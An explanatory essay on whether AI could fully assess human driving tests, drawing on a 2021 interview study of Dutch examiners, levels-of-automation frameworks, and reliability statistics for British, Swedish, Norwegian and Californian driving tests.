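# Whether AI could fully evaluate a human driver, and what would lead examiners to trust its verdict

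## What an examiner decides and what full automation would replace

A practical driving test is a short drive used to decide whether the candidate may drive alone. In Great Britain and the Netherlands, an examiner sits in the car, gives directions, watches, and then announces a pass or fail. Under *Car driving test*, the official guidance for British examiners, the candidate drives for at least 30 minutes and the whole test takes 38 to 40 minutes. The Dutch drive lasts 35 minutes.

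Cars and phones now carry cameras, radar and other sensors that record much of what an examiner looks at. This could make possible an automated verdict, which a computer works out from recorded data with no human judgement. In early 2021, Driessen, Picco and colleagues interviewed 37 examiners from the CBR, the Dutch organisation that runs driving tests, about the use of data in their work (*Driving examiners' views on data-driven assessment of test candidates*, 2021). The interviewers asked whether artificial intelligence could one day assess a driver completely and, if so, what it would take for the examiner to rely on it.

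Whether a machine can make the whole judgement is a separate question from what would justify relying on it. A system might judge drivers very well without the licensing authority having any evidence that it does, and an authority might come to rely on a system that judges them badly. Making the whole judgement is also a demanding standard, because it means that no human judgement enters the pass or fail decision, including the decision on driving in real traffic.

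### The examiner's seven functions

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to perform. Automation should therefore be assessed function by function rather than for the job as a whole. A driving examiner has at least seven functions: checking identity, choosing the route, keeping the car safe, calming the candidate, observing the drive, judging it, and explaining the verdict.

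In Britain, the examiner first checks the candidate's identity in the waiting room, comparing the licence photograph with the person and the licence signature with one the candidate has just written on a tablet, because people sometimes send a better driver in their place. On the road, the examiner gives directions in good time and changes the route if the test is running early or late. The examiner is not legally in charge of the car and is not supervising the candidate, so they step in only when public safety requires it, by giving a warning or advice or by working the controls.

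Examiners' official duties also include calming candidates. British examiners offer a few words of reassurance to a candidate who is clearly struggling with nerves. Dutch examiners talk with candidates before the drive, when candidates can mention what helps them relax and whether they want conversation on the way, according to the Dutch autism association (NVA, 2026).

Explaining the verdict takes longer in the Netherlands than in Britain. The CBR's timetable, in *Impactanalyse inkorten praktijkexamen B*, an analysis of the effects of shortening the test, allots 10 to 15 minutes of a 55-minute appointment to the closing talk. If the candidate failed, the examiner goes through the parts they failed, with examples. If they passed, the examiner reviews the drive and compares it with a self-reflection form they filled in beforehand. A British examiner briefly explains the faults but may not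 discuss them at length, and the decision is final.

In principle, only two of the examiner's functions, observing and judging, produce the verdict. A computer could take over both while a person in the car still checked licences and stayed ready to brake, so the verdict could be fully automated without removing that person. But the functions are harder to separate in practice than in a list.

Take the route. Sturzbecher, Bönninger and Rüdel, in *Optimisation of the Practical Driving Test* (2008), a German report on the theory behind the test, treat it as systematic observation of behaviour and divide the examiner's work into five steps:

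1. plan and structure the situation in which to observe;
2. observe the candidate;
3. assess what the candidate did;
4. verify that there is enough to go on;
5. decide.

The examiner can repeat this loop several times during a drive, using what they have seen so far to decide what to look for next. One Dutch examiner told Driessen and colleagues that if a candidate has trouble with roundabouts, the examiner picks a stretch with many roundabouts and tests the point again. A system that only scores a finished recording cannot retest the candidate, so it has to work with less evidence than the examiner would have had. To avoid this, the system would also have to choose the route.

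An examiner's use of the dual-control brake causes a similar difficulty, because nobody can know for certain what the candidate would have done otherwise. British examiners record the intervention on the test report as "examiner took action", and it counts as evidence about the drive. Suppose a computer scored the test while a human attendant kept the car safe. If the computer treated the attendant's braking as a fault, the verdict would still depend partly on human judgement.

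### Counting faults, or forming an overall picture

British examiners grade faults and count them. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, defines three grades in its *Guide to assessment and marking*. A dangerous fault involves actual danger to the candidate, the examiner, the public or property. A serious fault is potentially dangerous or breaks the law. A driving fault falls short of what a safe and competent driver would do, but isn't dangerous in itself. *Driving test faults and your result* gives the pass mark as no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous faults.

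This looks easy to program, and the last step is: given the graded faults, a spreadsheet could produce the verdict. The grading is where the work lies. DVSA's own example is a candidate pulling out of a junction:

| What happened at the junction | Grade | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate looked, but misjudged the distance of an approaching vehicle, which had to slow down; safety was not at risk | Driving fault | Counts towards the limit of 15 |
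| The candidate did not look effectively and was unaware of anyone who might have been there | Serious fault | Fail |
| The candidate did not look effectively and badly misjudged an approaching vehicle; the examiner had to act to avoid a collision | Dangerous fault | Fail |

The car could follow nearly the same path in all three rows until the examiner acts. The rows differ in where the candidate looked, what was coming, and whether someone had to step in. The serious fault can occur with no other vehicle present.

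Slips too small to record have their own grade below the driving fault, and DVSA gives examiners rules of thumb for borderline cases. To decide whether to record a slip, the examiner imagines that it is the candidate's sixteenth fault and asks whether they could justify a fail on it. To decide whether a fault should fail the candidate outright, the examiner imagines that the rest of the drive was perfect. The examiner can also ask what would have made the fault worse or better. For example, a candidate who brushes the kerb while pulling up would have done worse to mount it, but would have been fine stopping slightly further out.

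The examiner also decides when a repeated driving fault, such as failing to check the mirrors, has become a serious one, so the result is not simply a sum of the faults.

Dutch examiners no longer use fault scores. They assess seven elements: driving off, driving on straight and winding roads, behaviour at and near intersections, merging and exiting, overtaking and moving sideways, behaviour at and near special road sections, and special manoeuvres. A written driving procedure sets out what the CBR expects on each. The examiner forms an overall picture instead of applying a fixed limit on mistakes, so a good drive can outweigh an error. One examiner told Driessen and colleagues that braking too late once was acceptable in an otherwise very good drive.

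Britain and the Netherlands treat examiner interventions differently. A British candidate fails if the examiner has to brake to prevent a collision, because that counts as a dangerous fault. In the Netherlands, any intervention used to mean a fail. Dutch examiners may now decide for themselves how much an intervention counts, and one of them was "very happy" with the change.

To automate the British scheme, a system would have to grade every event in context and then do simple arithmetic. For the Dutch scheme, it would have to judge events in the same way and then weigh good driving against bad. Because the Dutch verdict is based on an overall picture, with no formula for combining events, the system would probably have to learn the weights from past verdicts, along with any inconsistencies in them.

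### On a track and in traffic

A track test, called a yard test in the Gulf states, consists of set manoeuvres on a closed course. An on-road test takes place in public traffic. Britain uses both for lorries, buses and coaches. The test for those vehicles was split into off-road exercises and on-road driving in 2021, according to the update notes to *Understanding your driving test result*. The British car test takes place mostly on the road, but the guidance for examiners also puts technical control of the vehicle and behaviour in traffic under separate headings.

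Designers fix the course of a track test in advance, so they can define much of what counts as correct driving geometrically, such as whether the wheels are inside the bay. This is a large part of why some licensing authorities already let machines decide track tests.

A measurement of speed, gap or braking means little without its traffic context, because whether the driving was right depends on the road, the signs and what other road users were doing. For example, when a candidate stops at a junction with no stop sign, the speed trace shows only a car slowing to zero. Stopping is correct if a car is coming, but if the road is clear, a British examiner can mark it as undue hesitation.

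The division isn't exact, because assessing even a manoeuvre that seems purely geometrical takes some common sense and a record of where the candidate looked. When a British candidate reverses into a parking bay, the examiner judges whether a driver could reasonably leave the car in that position, given the car park and the conditions. The examiner also expects the candidate to look all round, even if nobody is there.

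### What it means for a verdict to be right

A false pass occurs when a candidate below the standard passes, such as one who never checks for cyclists but meets none during the test. A false fail occurs when a candidate who meets the standard fails, for example because a sensor records their glance at the mirror as a missed check.

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between failing a competent driver and passing a substandard one. Suppose that 100 people take a test and exactly half of them meet the standard. System A fails 5 of the competent candidates and passes 10 of the substandard ones. System B fails 14 of the competent candidates and passes only 1 of the substandard ones. Both systems are right 85 times out of 100, but A allows ten substandard drivers to drive alone, while B makes fourteen competent drivers pay another fee and wait for another test.

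The example also assumes that somebody knows who really meets the standard. In practice, researchers score a system against a reference verdict that they take as correct. This verdict usually comes from examiners, so it matters a good deal how far examiners agree with one another. Sturzbecher and colleagues hold the driving test to the usual criteria of psychological testing, including reliability (whether the test gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it should).

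Examiners' verdicts can be reliable in two ways. Inter-examiner agreement is how often two examiners watching the same drive give the same verdict. If they watch 100 drives and agree on 90, their agreement is 90%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Test-retest agreement is how often a candidate gets the same verdict on two separate tests. If 100 candidates retake the test a few days later with a different examiner and 70 get the same result, test-retest agreement is 70%. It is likely to be lower than inter-examiner agreement because traffic, weather and nerves change from day to day. Short tests lower it further, as does having many candidates who are only just good enough.

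Software can easily achieve a kind of consistency that examiners can't, because a fixed program always returns the same verdict on the same recording. That consistency doesn't make the verdict correct, and it doesn't remove differences in conditions between tests, such as a bus that blocks a junction one day but not another.

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts later driving, especially crashes. A study could follow 1,000 new drivers who passed with hardly any faults and 1,000 who barely passed. If 40 of the first group and 80 of the second crash within a year, the fault count has some predictive validity. If 60 crash in each group, it has none. Such a study can't include people who failed, because they aren't driving alone and so have no comparable crash record until they pass.

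### Degrees of automation

Between an examiner with a clipboard and a computer that issues verdicts unaided lie many arrangements. The engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked them in 1992 on a scale of ten levels, which in brief run as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
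6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if they ask.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it is set to do so in that case.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Driessen and colleagues apply the scale to driver testing. Speed graphs or colour-coded scores that an examiner looks at after the drive belong at level 2 or 3, the highest levels the Dutch examiners would accept. At level 5, software might flag deviant driving and propose a fail, which would stand only if the examiner confirmed it. Their example of level 7 is Dubai's track test, where a computer reportedly gives the verdict and people learn of it afterwards.

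Sheridan's levels fit driving tests loosely at the low end. They describe a choice among actions, and an examiner has only two, pass or fail. A graph of speed is information, not one of those actions. A later version of the idea suits driving tests better. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of function (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision) and lets each have its own level.

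The British car test is already partly automated after the examiner makes a decision. When an examiner passes a candidate, a computer sends the result to the national licensing agency, and an eligible candidate can receive the full licence without applying for it. Cameras and sensors could likewise take over most of the work of gathering evidence about the candidate's driving, while the examiner still decides the result.

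Full evaluation requires both analysis and decision to be automated at level 7 or above, in traffic as well as on a track. At levels 5 and 6, an examiner still takes part in the decision, at least formally. But an examiner who has two minutes to veto a computed fail while the next candidate waits may approve whatever result appears on the screen. The test would then work much like level 7, even though the rules put it at level 6.

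## What examiners say they would accept

Examiners would have to work alongside an automated verdict and defend it to the people who failed. Their opinions show which uses of data they want, which they would resist, and why, but not whether a computer would judge drivers accurately. The interview study by Driessen and colleagues appears to be the fullest published account of those opinions.

### The 37 interviews

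The researchers emailed 17 test managers across the Netherlands, who supplied the contact details of examiners willing to talk. Thirty-nine examiners signed up and two cancelled, leaving 37 (28 men and 9 women). They came from all twelve provinces and tested car drivers for the CBR. On average, they had been examiners for nine years, ranging from one to 29, and held 37 tests a week. About half had taught driving before becoming examiners.

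The interviews took place by video call between 15 February and 1 March 2021, 26 in Dutch and 11 in English. Each lasted about an hour. The interviewers followed a written guide but could ask follow-up questions. They asked first about the strengths and weaknesses of the current test, then about what data might add, and only late in the interview about whether AI could fully assess a driver. The researchers transcribed the recordings, tagged the answers, and counted each examiner at most once per answer.

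The sample probably leans towards examiners who are comfortable with the subject, because they volunteered and their managers put them forward. The researchers also told participants in advance that they wanted to know what vehicle data examiners would like "to support their judgment", which presents data as help for a human judge. Participants then spent most of an hour on helpful graphs, which may have made fully replacing examiners seem stranger than if the conversation had started there.

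### Explaining a verdict and reaching one

The interviews revealed a distinction between explanation aids and decision aids that was not in the interview guide. An explanation aid is data that an examiner shows to justify a verdict they have already reached, while a decision aid is data or advice that they use to reach a verdict. Of the 37 examiners, 36 wanted data as an explanation aid, but more than half did not want it as a decision aid.

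Examiners wanted explanation aids because some candidates refuse to accept a fail, and a few become aggressive or file a complaint. One examiner saw data as useful only for avoiding such scenes, and would show it after the test "to back up my story". Another described an almost daily dispute in which the examiner uses the dual-control brake and the candidate insists that they were braking too. A sensor on each pedal would settle this by recording who braked.

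The figure for decision aids is less certain than the one for explanation aids. Driessen and colleagues give no exact count, so "more than half" could mean any number from 19 upwards, and the interviewers asked the follow-up question about decisions often but not always. Several examiners wanted this kind of help. One suspected that examiners might remember bad moments better than good ones, or the reverse, and thought that looking at the data before announcing the result could surprise them.

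From this, the researchers placed the examiners at level 2 or 3 of Sheridan's scale. This is the researchers' interpretation, because the guide had no question about levels.

### Which data, and in what form

When the interviewers asked for ideas, 22 examiners suggested recording where the candidate looks and 20 suggested recording speed. Ten mentioned distances to other road users or objects, eight mentioned position on the road, and eight mentioned braking.

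The interviewers then showed seven suggestions of their own, in random order, and asked for a rating of each from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful):

- video clips of critical situations
- the driver's posture and actions, such as checking mirrors
- distance to pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles
- acceleration and braking forces
- fuel economy
- speed
- failures to follow traffic rules

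Distance averaged 4.4 and speed 3.9, compared with 3.5 across all seven. Fuel economy came last. It is formally part of the Dutch test, but examiners said nobody fails because of it, and they can hear an over-revving engine without a sensor.

The examiners' enthusiasm for gaze data calls for some caution, because many had recently had training on eye movements and none of the seven suggestions covered gaze alone. The suggestion that included mirror checks also included posture, which interested examiners very little. One said that a candidate who drives better sitting backwards should do so.

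Examiners' average rating of data had almost no correlation with their age (0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) or years in the job (−0.03). But with only 37 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.33 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so a weak relation could still exist.

Examiners mostly wanted the data after the drive. During the drive they are watching the traffic and the candidate, and they thought they could use at most a glance at a speed reading or a warning sound when a pedestrian is too close. Even afterwards, they have only a few minutes before they announce the verdict. One suggested adding a short pause to think over the data alone. In France, candidates hear the result a few days later, which would leave examiners far more time.

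Examiners differed on how much raw data they wanted. Many asked for colour codes, percentages or simple graphs because they lacked the time for more. A few wanted a large amount of information because they saw analysing it as the examiner's job, not the computer's. In their discussion, Driessen and colleagues put the demand more strongly, writing that examiners stressed access to raw data or graphs because they have to explain how they reached the verdict. Examiners disagreed less about context. They found a single measurement of little use, and wanted speed, braking and distance together with a map of the route and video of the scene.

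One examiner proposed a traffic light for each of the seven elements of the Dutch test, so that merging might be green and intersections red. This display would judge as well as explain, because a computer that marks intersections red has already assessed how the candidate handled them, whereas a speed graph leaves that assessment to the examiner. The examiner would still announce the result, but the computer would do much of the analysis behind it.

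### Whether a computer could do the whole job

Sixteen examiners thought AI would one day be able to fully assess a driver, and they expected this to take 15 to 40 years (2036 to 2061). Eight thought it would never be feasible. Driessen and colleagues do not report what the other 13 answered.

The researchers conclude that examiners regarded a fully automated test as unfeasible for the coming decades, but their counts show slightly more support for automation. Of the 24 examiners with a reported answer, 16 said AI could fully evaluate a driver, and the earliest date any of them gave is now about ten years away. One of the 16 had reacted to the idea of data in the test with "my feeling says no", yet thought that people might begin to trust such a system in about 30 years.

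None of this is good evidence about when AI will be able to fully evaluate a driver. Examiners are experts on learner drivers and have no special knowledge of how fast AI develops. The interviews also took place in 2021, 21 months before the release of ChatGPT and before the public could use vision-language models, which are AI models that answer questions about images or video in words. An examiner who said that a computer cannot understand a traffic scene was describing the computers available at the time.

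Self-interest could also have influenced the examiners' answers. Most said they were not worried about being replaced, and one compared the job to that of airline pilots, who are still needed. Another said some colleagues did fear for their jobs. The objections should still be judged on their merits, because an argument can be sound even if the person making it has something to lose.

### Traffic insight and the whole environment

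One examiner said that the test really measures traffic insight, and called the word "so elusive". The examiner did not rule out being replaced, though, and said it should be possible if a computer could measure traffic insight.

When a skill is hard to define, a programmer who has to write rules has a serious problem. It is a smaller problem for a system that learns from examples, and examiners themselves manage without a definition. They also cannot see the skill directly. Another examiner admitted that they can tell whether a candidate has perceived something only from what the candidate does. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars and the candidate lifts off the accelerator before any child appears, the examiner infers insight from the ball, the pedal and the timing, all of which cameras and sensors could record.

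The lack of a definition of traffic insight is a bigger problem when checking the system, because the most obvious check is then whether it agrees with examiners. A system that copies examiners will miss the same things they do.

Driessen and colleagues offer a better version of the objection. They argue that computers perceive well through sensors but have difficulty comprehending a traffic situation and anticipating what comes next, which is also why automated cars struggle to predict other road users. This is a claim about what machines can do, so experiments can test it and technical progress could make it outdated. Four years later, in his Delft doctoral thesis, *Assessing Human Drivers*, Driessen (2025) called AI techniques promising for judging driving in context, although he described his own two experiments with them as preliminary.

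Another examiner objected that a computer would need a huge amount of data, because road safety depends on everything that happens on the road and in the driver's head. The objection is weaker on the amount of data, because cameras can face in every direction at once, while an examiner has one pair of eyes and sits on one side of the car. An examiner also can't observe what is in the driver's head.

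The harder problem is identifying what is relevant. On a busy street with fifty moving things, whether the candidate braked correctly may depend on one cyclist. More sensors will record the cyclist, but the system still has to recognise that the cyclist is the one that mattered. Examiners therefore asked for video and a map alongside the numbers.

### Grey cases

Examiners raised several kinds of grey cases, which call for different answers. One imagined a candidate who drives at 60 km/h in a 50 zone because the situation requires it for a while. That shouldn't mean an automatic fail. A system that only compares speed with the limit would get this wrong, but one that also considered the surrounding traffic might not. The problem in this example is missing context, which better sensing and interpretation could supply.

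Another examiner complained that computers are more black-and-white than people. But software can give a drive a score of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it can flag the score as uncertain. The verdict has to be a pass or a fail, but human examiners also have to make that choice in every borderline case.

A third examiner said that feeling plays a large role and that pure data could never sort out the grey cases. When asked about intuition, however, examiners said it may guide where they look but does not decide the verdict. One insisted that an examiner cannot fail anyone without facts. If that is how examiners work, feeling is a way of finding facts, and a computer could find the same facts another way. If feeling does sometimes decide the verdict, examiners have a problem of their own, because they can't explain such a verdict to the candidate.

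These replies do not fully answer the objection. Two competent examiners may reach different verdicts on a borderline drive, leaving no agreed verdict for a computer to match. A sensible design would have the computer pass such cases to a person, but then the computer would not be fully evaluating drivers in the cases where examiners say judgement matters most.

### Testing a weakness again

Examiners most often named their own flexibility in weighing faults and choosing the route as a strength, with 14 of the 37 mentioning it. Software that only scores a finished recording can't re-test a weakness, which is a sound objection to it.

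This objection is much less convincing against a system that runs the test while the candidate drives. Such a system would need a running score for each element, a measure of confidence in each score, and a map of which roads test which skills. It could then send the candidate to three more roundabouts if the score for roundabouts was still uncertain. Dutch candidates already follow a navigation system for 10 to 15 minutes of the drive, so taking directions from a machine would not be new to them. The examiner who proposed the traffic lights had this use in mind, and wanted to re-test anything marked yellow or red. Examiners are too busy to study data during a drive, but a computer could process it throughout.

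Nobody in the interviews described a system of that kind, and building one would be much harder than scoring a recording. It would also be limited to the same 35 minutes as a human examiner. Twenty of the 37 examiners named lack of time as a weakness of the current test, and some said they cannot always re-test what they would like to in that time.

Re-testing also reduces fairness. Eight examiners listed variation between tests as a weakness, and one admitted that some colleagues choose harder routes than they need to. A test that adapts to each candidate gathers better evidence about that candidate but makes candidates harder to compare.

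This objection is also the one most closely tied to the Netherlands, where routes are not fixed. Examiners in countries with fixed routes have much less freedom to lose. Driessen and colleagues expect opinions about data to differ between countries for reasons like this.

### What examiners can and cannot see for themselves

Many examiners thought they did not need help. "I know how to decide if somebody passes or fails," one said. Another argued that a competent examiner can simply see when a candidate drives too fast or follows too closely.

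That may often be true for speed and distance, but gaze is different. An examiner has to watch the road as well as the candidate, and one admitted that nobody can follow a candidate's eyes for the whole test: "We miss some things, I think, sometimes in really important moments." A camera pointed at the driver's face could record their eyes throughout. But examiners also said that some candidates look straight at a car and pull out anyway, while others never seem to look yet respond to everything. The recording would therefore fill a gap in the examiner's evidence, but it wouldn't prove what the candidate had noticed.

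A second problem with the claim that examiners already judge well is that they rarely find out whether they were right. The examiner who knew how to decide also reported having no idea how candidates drove after the test. Others were sure that some candidates drive carefully only for the test. Without feedback on later driving, examiners' confidence is weak evidence of their accuracy. Stronger evidence would have to come from measuring how often examiners agree with each other and how their candidates later drive.

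Ten examiners valued the human side of the test, above all putting nervous candidates at ease. A person in the car could still do that while a computer scored the drive. But one examiner saw a risk in the human side, saying that the atmosphere an examiner creates, with remarks that may or may not be well meant, can push a candidate towards a certain verdict.

### What it would take

Under the interview guide, interviewers were to ask what it would take to rely on such a system only if an examiner had said that full assessment was possible. They therefore had no reason to ask the eight who said no, whose conditions would have been the most informative.

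Driessen and colleagues do not count or list the answers they got. The second chapter of Driessen's thesis reprints the study, but its passage on assessment by AI adds no answers. A few quotations come close to an answer. One examiner would accept replacement if a computer could measure traffic insight. Another thought trust would have to wait about 30 years because so much in traffic is uncertain.

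The objections do suggest what examiners would want to see. The following conditions are inferences from what they said about data and AI in general, and no examiner stated them as terms for accepting an automated verdict:

- The system takes in the road, the signs and other road users as well as the car's own movements, because examiners found single measurements of little use.
- It can tell a justified breach of a rule from a careless one, as in the example of driving at 60 in a 50 zone.
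- It can gather more evidence about a suspected weakness before it reaches a verdict.
- It can show the candidate the facts behind a fail, since examiners hold themselves to that rule.
- Nobody with an interest in the result can tamper with the data. One examiner did not trust driving instructors enough to accept data from lessons, because they could manipulate it.

Examiners might still resist a system that met all five conditions. One examiner said that whether candidates pass or fail "should be our judgment". This is a claim about who should decide, so evidence that the system is accurate can't refute it. A licensing authority might answer that the judgement belongs to the public, which bears the risk of a bad verdict, or it might agree that a person should remain answerable for taking away someone's chance to drive. Either way, the authority should keep the question of who is responsible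 separate from whether the system works.

In his thesis, Driessen attributes this attitude to professional autonomy and finds something similar among 3,708 Dutch truck drivers who answered a survey. The truck drivers had used the technology they were describing. They liked adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but complained that lane keeping and automatic emergency braking gave false alerts, and some had switched such features off. The examiners had to imagine their system, so nobody knows how they would react once they saw it judge drivers correctly or make mistakes.

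### Since 2021

The CBR has since built the sort of tool that examiners asked for. Driessen describes a prototype that records test drives using GPS, accelerometers and the car's diagnostic data, and displays the results on a dashboard within minutes of the test. An examiner can now say that the candidate was 10 km/h over the limit at the fourth intersection, instead of just saying that the candidate drove too fast. The CBR has used the prototype in internal training and plans to introduce the dashboard nationwide.

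Examiners found it easier to explain their verdicts with the dashboard, according to a 2024 conference paper by Diana Schippers and David Stefan, both of whom have worked for the CBR. Driessen's account mentions no comparison with examiners who worked without the dashboard. The dashboard helps examiners explain the verdict but leaves the decision to them. Driessen lists no camera among its sensors, so it can show that a candidate braked hard but may not show why.

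Later research with Dutch examiners and instructors has mostly been on a related subject, driver assistance systems (ADAS). *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam* (2023), a master's thesis from Delft, developed a method for examiners to assess how safely candidates use these systems. In *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*, Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) studied what driving instructors think about teaching people to use them.

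One of these later studies looked at how examiners behave around automation as well as what they say about it. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight CBR assessors, who train new examiners, in a car that appeared to drive itself through traffic jams but was controlled by a hidden human driver. The assessors were allowed to look away from the road while the system was on, but they generally kept watching the traffic and stayed ready to take over.

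That is consistent with assessors being reluctant to hand over judgement, but it is weak evidence. The rides were short, and an experimenter sat beside each assessor and asked them to say aloud what they noticed, which encourages anyone to pay attention. Supervising a car is also a different task from checking an AI's verdict on a driver.

No licensing body appears to have published a survey on whether examiners would rely on an automated verdict, and neither does CIECA, the international association of driver-testing bodies. CIECA's members have seen a more modest version of the idea, the Dutch dashboard, which Schippers and Stefan presented at its 2024 congress in Dubai.

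Even less is known about what candidates would accept. The interviewers asked the 37 examiners to guess what candidates would think of data-driven assessment, but Driessen and colleagues left out the answers because they added little, and recommended asking candidates themselves. A candidate who fails might care more about whether someone will review the verdict than about who reached it. Of the 35 examiners who discussed sharing the data with the candidate, 34 were in favour.

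## How consistent human verdicts are and whether they predict crashes

An automated verdict should be at least as good as the human verdict it replaces, so a licensing authority needs to know how good human verdicts are. In most studies, two examiners who watch the same drive nearly always agree. But a candidate who retakes the test a few days later often gets a different result. Neither the number of faults on the test nor the examiner's judgment of who is dangerous predicts crashes well.

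### The same candidate, tested twice

Baughan and Sexton, of the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) in Britain, reported the main evidence on repeat tests in *Driving Tests* (2001). TRL recruited 366 people who had already booked a driving test and were willing to take a second one within a few days. The candidates learned neither result until they had finished both tests, and the second examiner did not know how the first test had gone.

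| | Passed second test | Failed second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 | 137 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 | 229 |
| Total | 155 | 211 | 366 |

The two results matched for 234 of the 366 candidates, a test-retest agreement of 64%. Among candidates who passed the first test, 58% passed the second, compared with 33% of those who failed the first. The first result therefore predicted the second only weakly.

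Some of that 64% is luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes the agreement two sets of verdicts would reach by chance. In TRL's study, 37.4% of candidates passed the first test and 42.3% passed the second. If the two results had nothing to do with each other, 15.9% of candidates would still pass both and 36.1% would fail both, which makes 51.9% agreement by chance (the parts are rounded). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

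kappa = (0.639 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.25

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the British tests got a quarter of the way.

These figures are old, and DVSA has changed the test several times since, most heavily in December 2017, when it doubled the independent driving to 20 minutes and introduced different manoeuvres. But one serious fault still means a fail, and that rule explains much of the inconsistency.

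### Why a perfect judge would do little better

Baughan and Sexton attribute the kappa of 0.25 mainly to the candidates rather than the examiners, because many candidates take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. They report that two British examiners sitting in the same car for check tests agreed on the outcome at very high rates, although they give no figure.

They support this with a simple model. Suppose that a candidate makes serious errors at random moments, at an average rate of L per test. The number of errors in any one test then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many random events fall in a fixed period. The probability of exactly k errors is

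P(k) = e^(−L) × L^k / k!

One serious error is enough to fail, so the candidate passes only when k = 0. The chance of passing is therefore

p = e^(−L)

If the candidate takes two tests and the errors in one have no effect on the other, the chance of passing both is p² and the chance of failing both is (1 − p)². Test-retest agreement is the sum:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For a candidate who makes one serious error per test on average, p is 0.37, and agreement is 0.14 + 0.40, or about 53%.

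| Average serious errors per test (L) | Chance of passing | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 52% |
| 1 | 37% | 53% |
| 2 | 14% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 96% |

Even if the examiner notices every serious error and grades it correctly, as the model assumes, agreement falls to about 50% for candidates in the middle of the range. Only very good and very bad candidates get consistent results. Agreement is lowest, at exactly 50%, when L = 0.69, where the candidate is equally likely to pass or fail.

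If every candidate had the same L, kappa would be zero even with perfect judging, because the first result would not help predict the second. But real candidates differ. Suppose half of them have a 65% chance of passing on any given day and the other half have a 15% chance. Overall, 40% would pass, as in the TRL study, and the two results would agree for 54.5% of the stronger half and 74.5% of the weaker half, or about 64% of all candidates. Flawless examiners could therefore have produced TRL's result, but so could examiners who made some errors, given a different mix of candidates.

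The model gives each candidate the same L on both days, although conditions change. Baughan and Sexton therefore treat its figures as the highest agreement possible when nothing else goes wrong.

Verdicts would be more consistent if they depended on more events, which would require either a longer test or counting smaller, more frequent errors. Suppose one candidate averages 0.5 serious errors per test and another averages 1.5. If a single serious error means failure, test-retest agreement is 52% for the first candidate and 65% for the second. If they make ten times as many minor errors, averaging 5 and 15, and fail on the eleventh, agreement rises to 97% and 79%.

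In May 1999, Britain began to fail candidates who accumulated too many less serious faults. The limit of 15 was so lenient that fewer than one candidate in 200 failed because of it. The plan was to lower the limit if research showed that this would fail people with a higher risk of accidents.

Software can log small deviations throughout a drive without fatigue. Under the model, a verdict based on hundreds of these deviations could be much more repeatable than one based on a single serious error, but it would be an improvement only if the deviations help predict crashes.

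### Two examiners in one car

Studies in Sweden, Norway and California have measured inter-examiner agreement by putting a second examiner in the car, with rather different results.

The largest study, *Licence to drive* (2019), a thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, covers 535 tests by 83 examiners. One of five selected supervising examiners accompanied each examiner for a day and assessed the same candidates. The two gave the same verdict in 93% of tests. At the end of the day, they compared their assessments and tried to explain any differences. Sometimes they had interpreted a rule differently, but the reason they suggested most often was that one sat in the front and the other in the back.

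In Norway, paired examiners agreed on 72% of candidates. Bjørnskau (2003), in *Stryk eller stå* ("Fail or pass"), analysed an experiment from autumn 2002 in which 90 candidates from Oslo and several smaller towns drove the same route around the town of Moss. Twelve examiners from the candidates' home areas worked in pairs, and the verdict of the one in the front seat counted. Both examiners passed 42 candidates and both failed 23. They disagreed on the other 25, which gave a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42.

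The Norwegian examiners disagreed even more about the faults than about the verdict. The roads administration's index adds one point for a minor fault, two for a larger one and five for a serious one, and subtracts one for each instance of notably good driving. The two examiners' totals for the same drive differed by 9.7 points on average. One candidate scored 41 with the first examiner and 79 with the second.

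California used a different statistic. Hagge (1994), in *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project*, evaluated a new road test on 480 first-time applicants at six offices. Each office had one pair of examiners, who scored every drive on separate sheets and swapped seats after each test. The reliability of the pass or fail result was 0.84. This is a correlation, so it shouldn't be read as 84% agreement. Since about 48% of applicants failed, and the examiners in a pair failed similar shares, a correlation of 0.84 works out at roughly 92% agreement:

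1 − 2 × 0.48 × 0.52 × (1 − 0.84) = 0.92

| Study | Drives | Who judged each drive | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Licence to drive*, Sweden | 535 | An examiner and one of five supervisors | 93% | Depends on the pass rate; 0.86 if half passed |
| Hagge, California | 480 | The same two colleagues at each office | About 92% (calculated) | About 0.84 |
| Bjørnskau, Norway | 90 | Two of 12 examiners, mostly from different offices | 72% | 0.42 |

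Chance alone doesn't explain the gap between Norway and the others. With 90 drives, the margin of error around Norway's 72% agreement runs from about 63% to 81%. Differences in study design probably explain part of the gap. The Norwegian organisers deliberately mixed examiners from different offices. Pairs from the same office agreed somewhat more often (78% against 71%), although that difference isn't statistically reliable. The Swedish supervisors were a small group who may have shared one idea of the standard, and the examiners knew that a supervisor was watching. In California, the two examiners in each pair were colleagues who had just trained together for a week.

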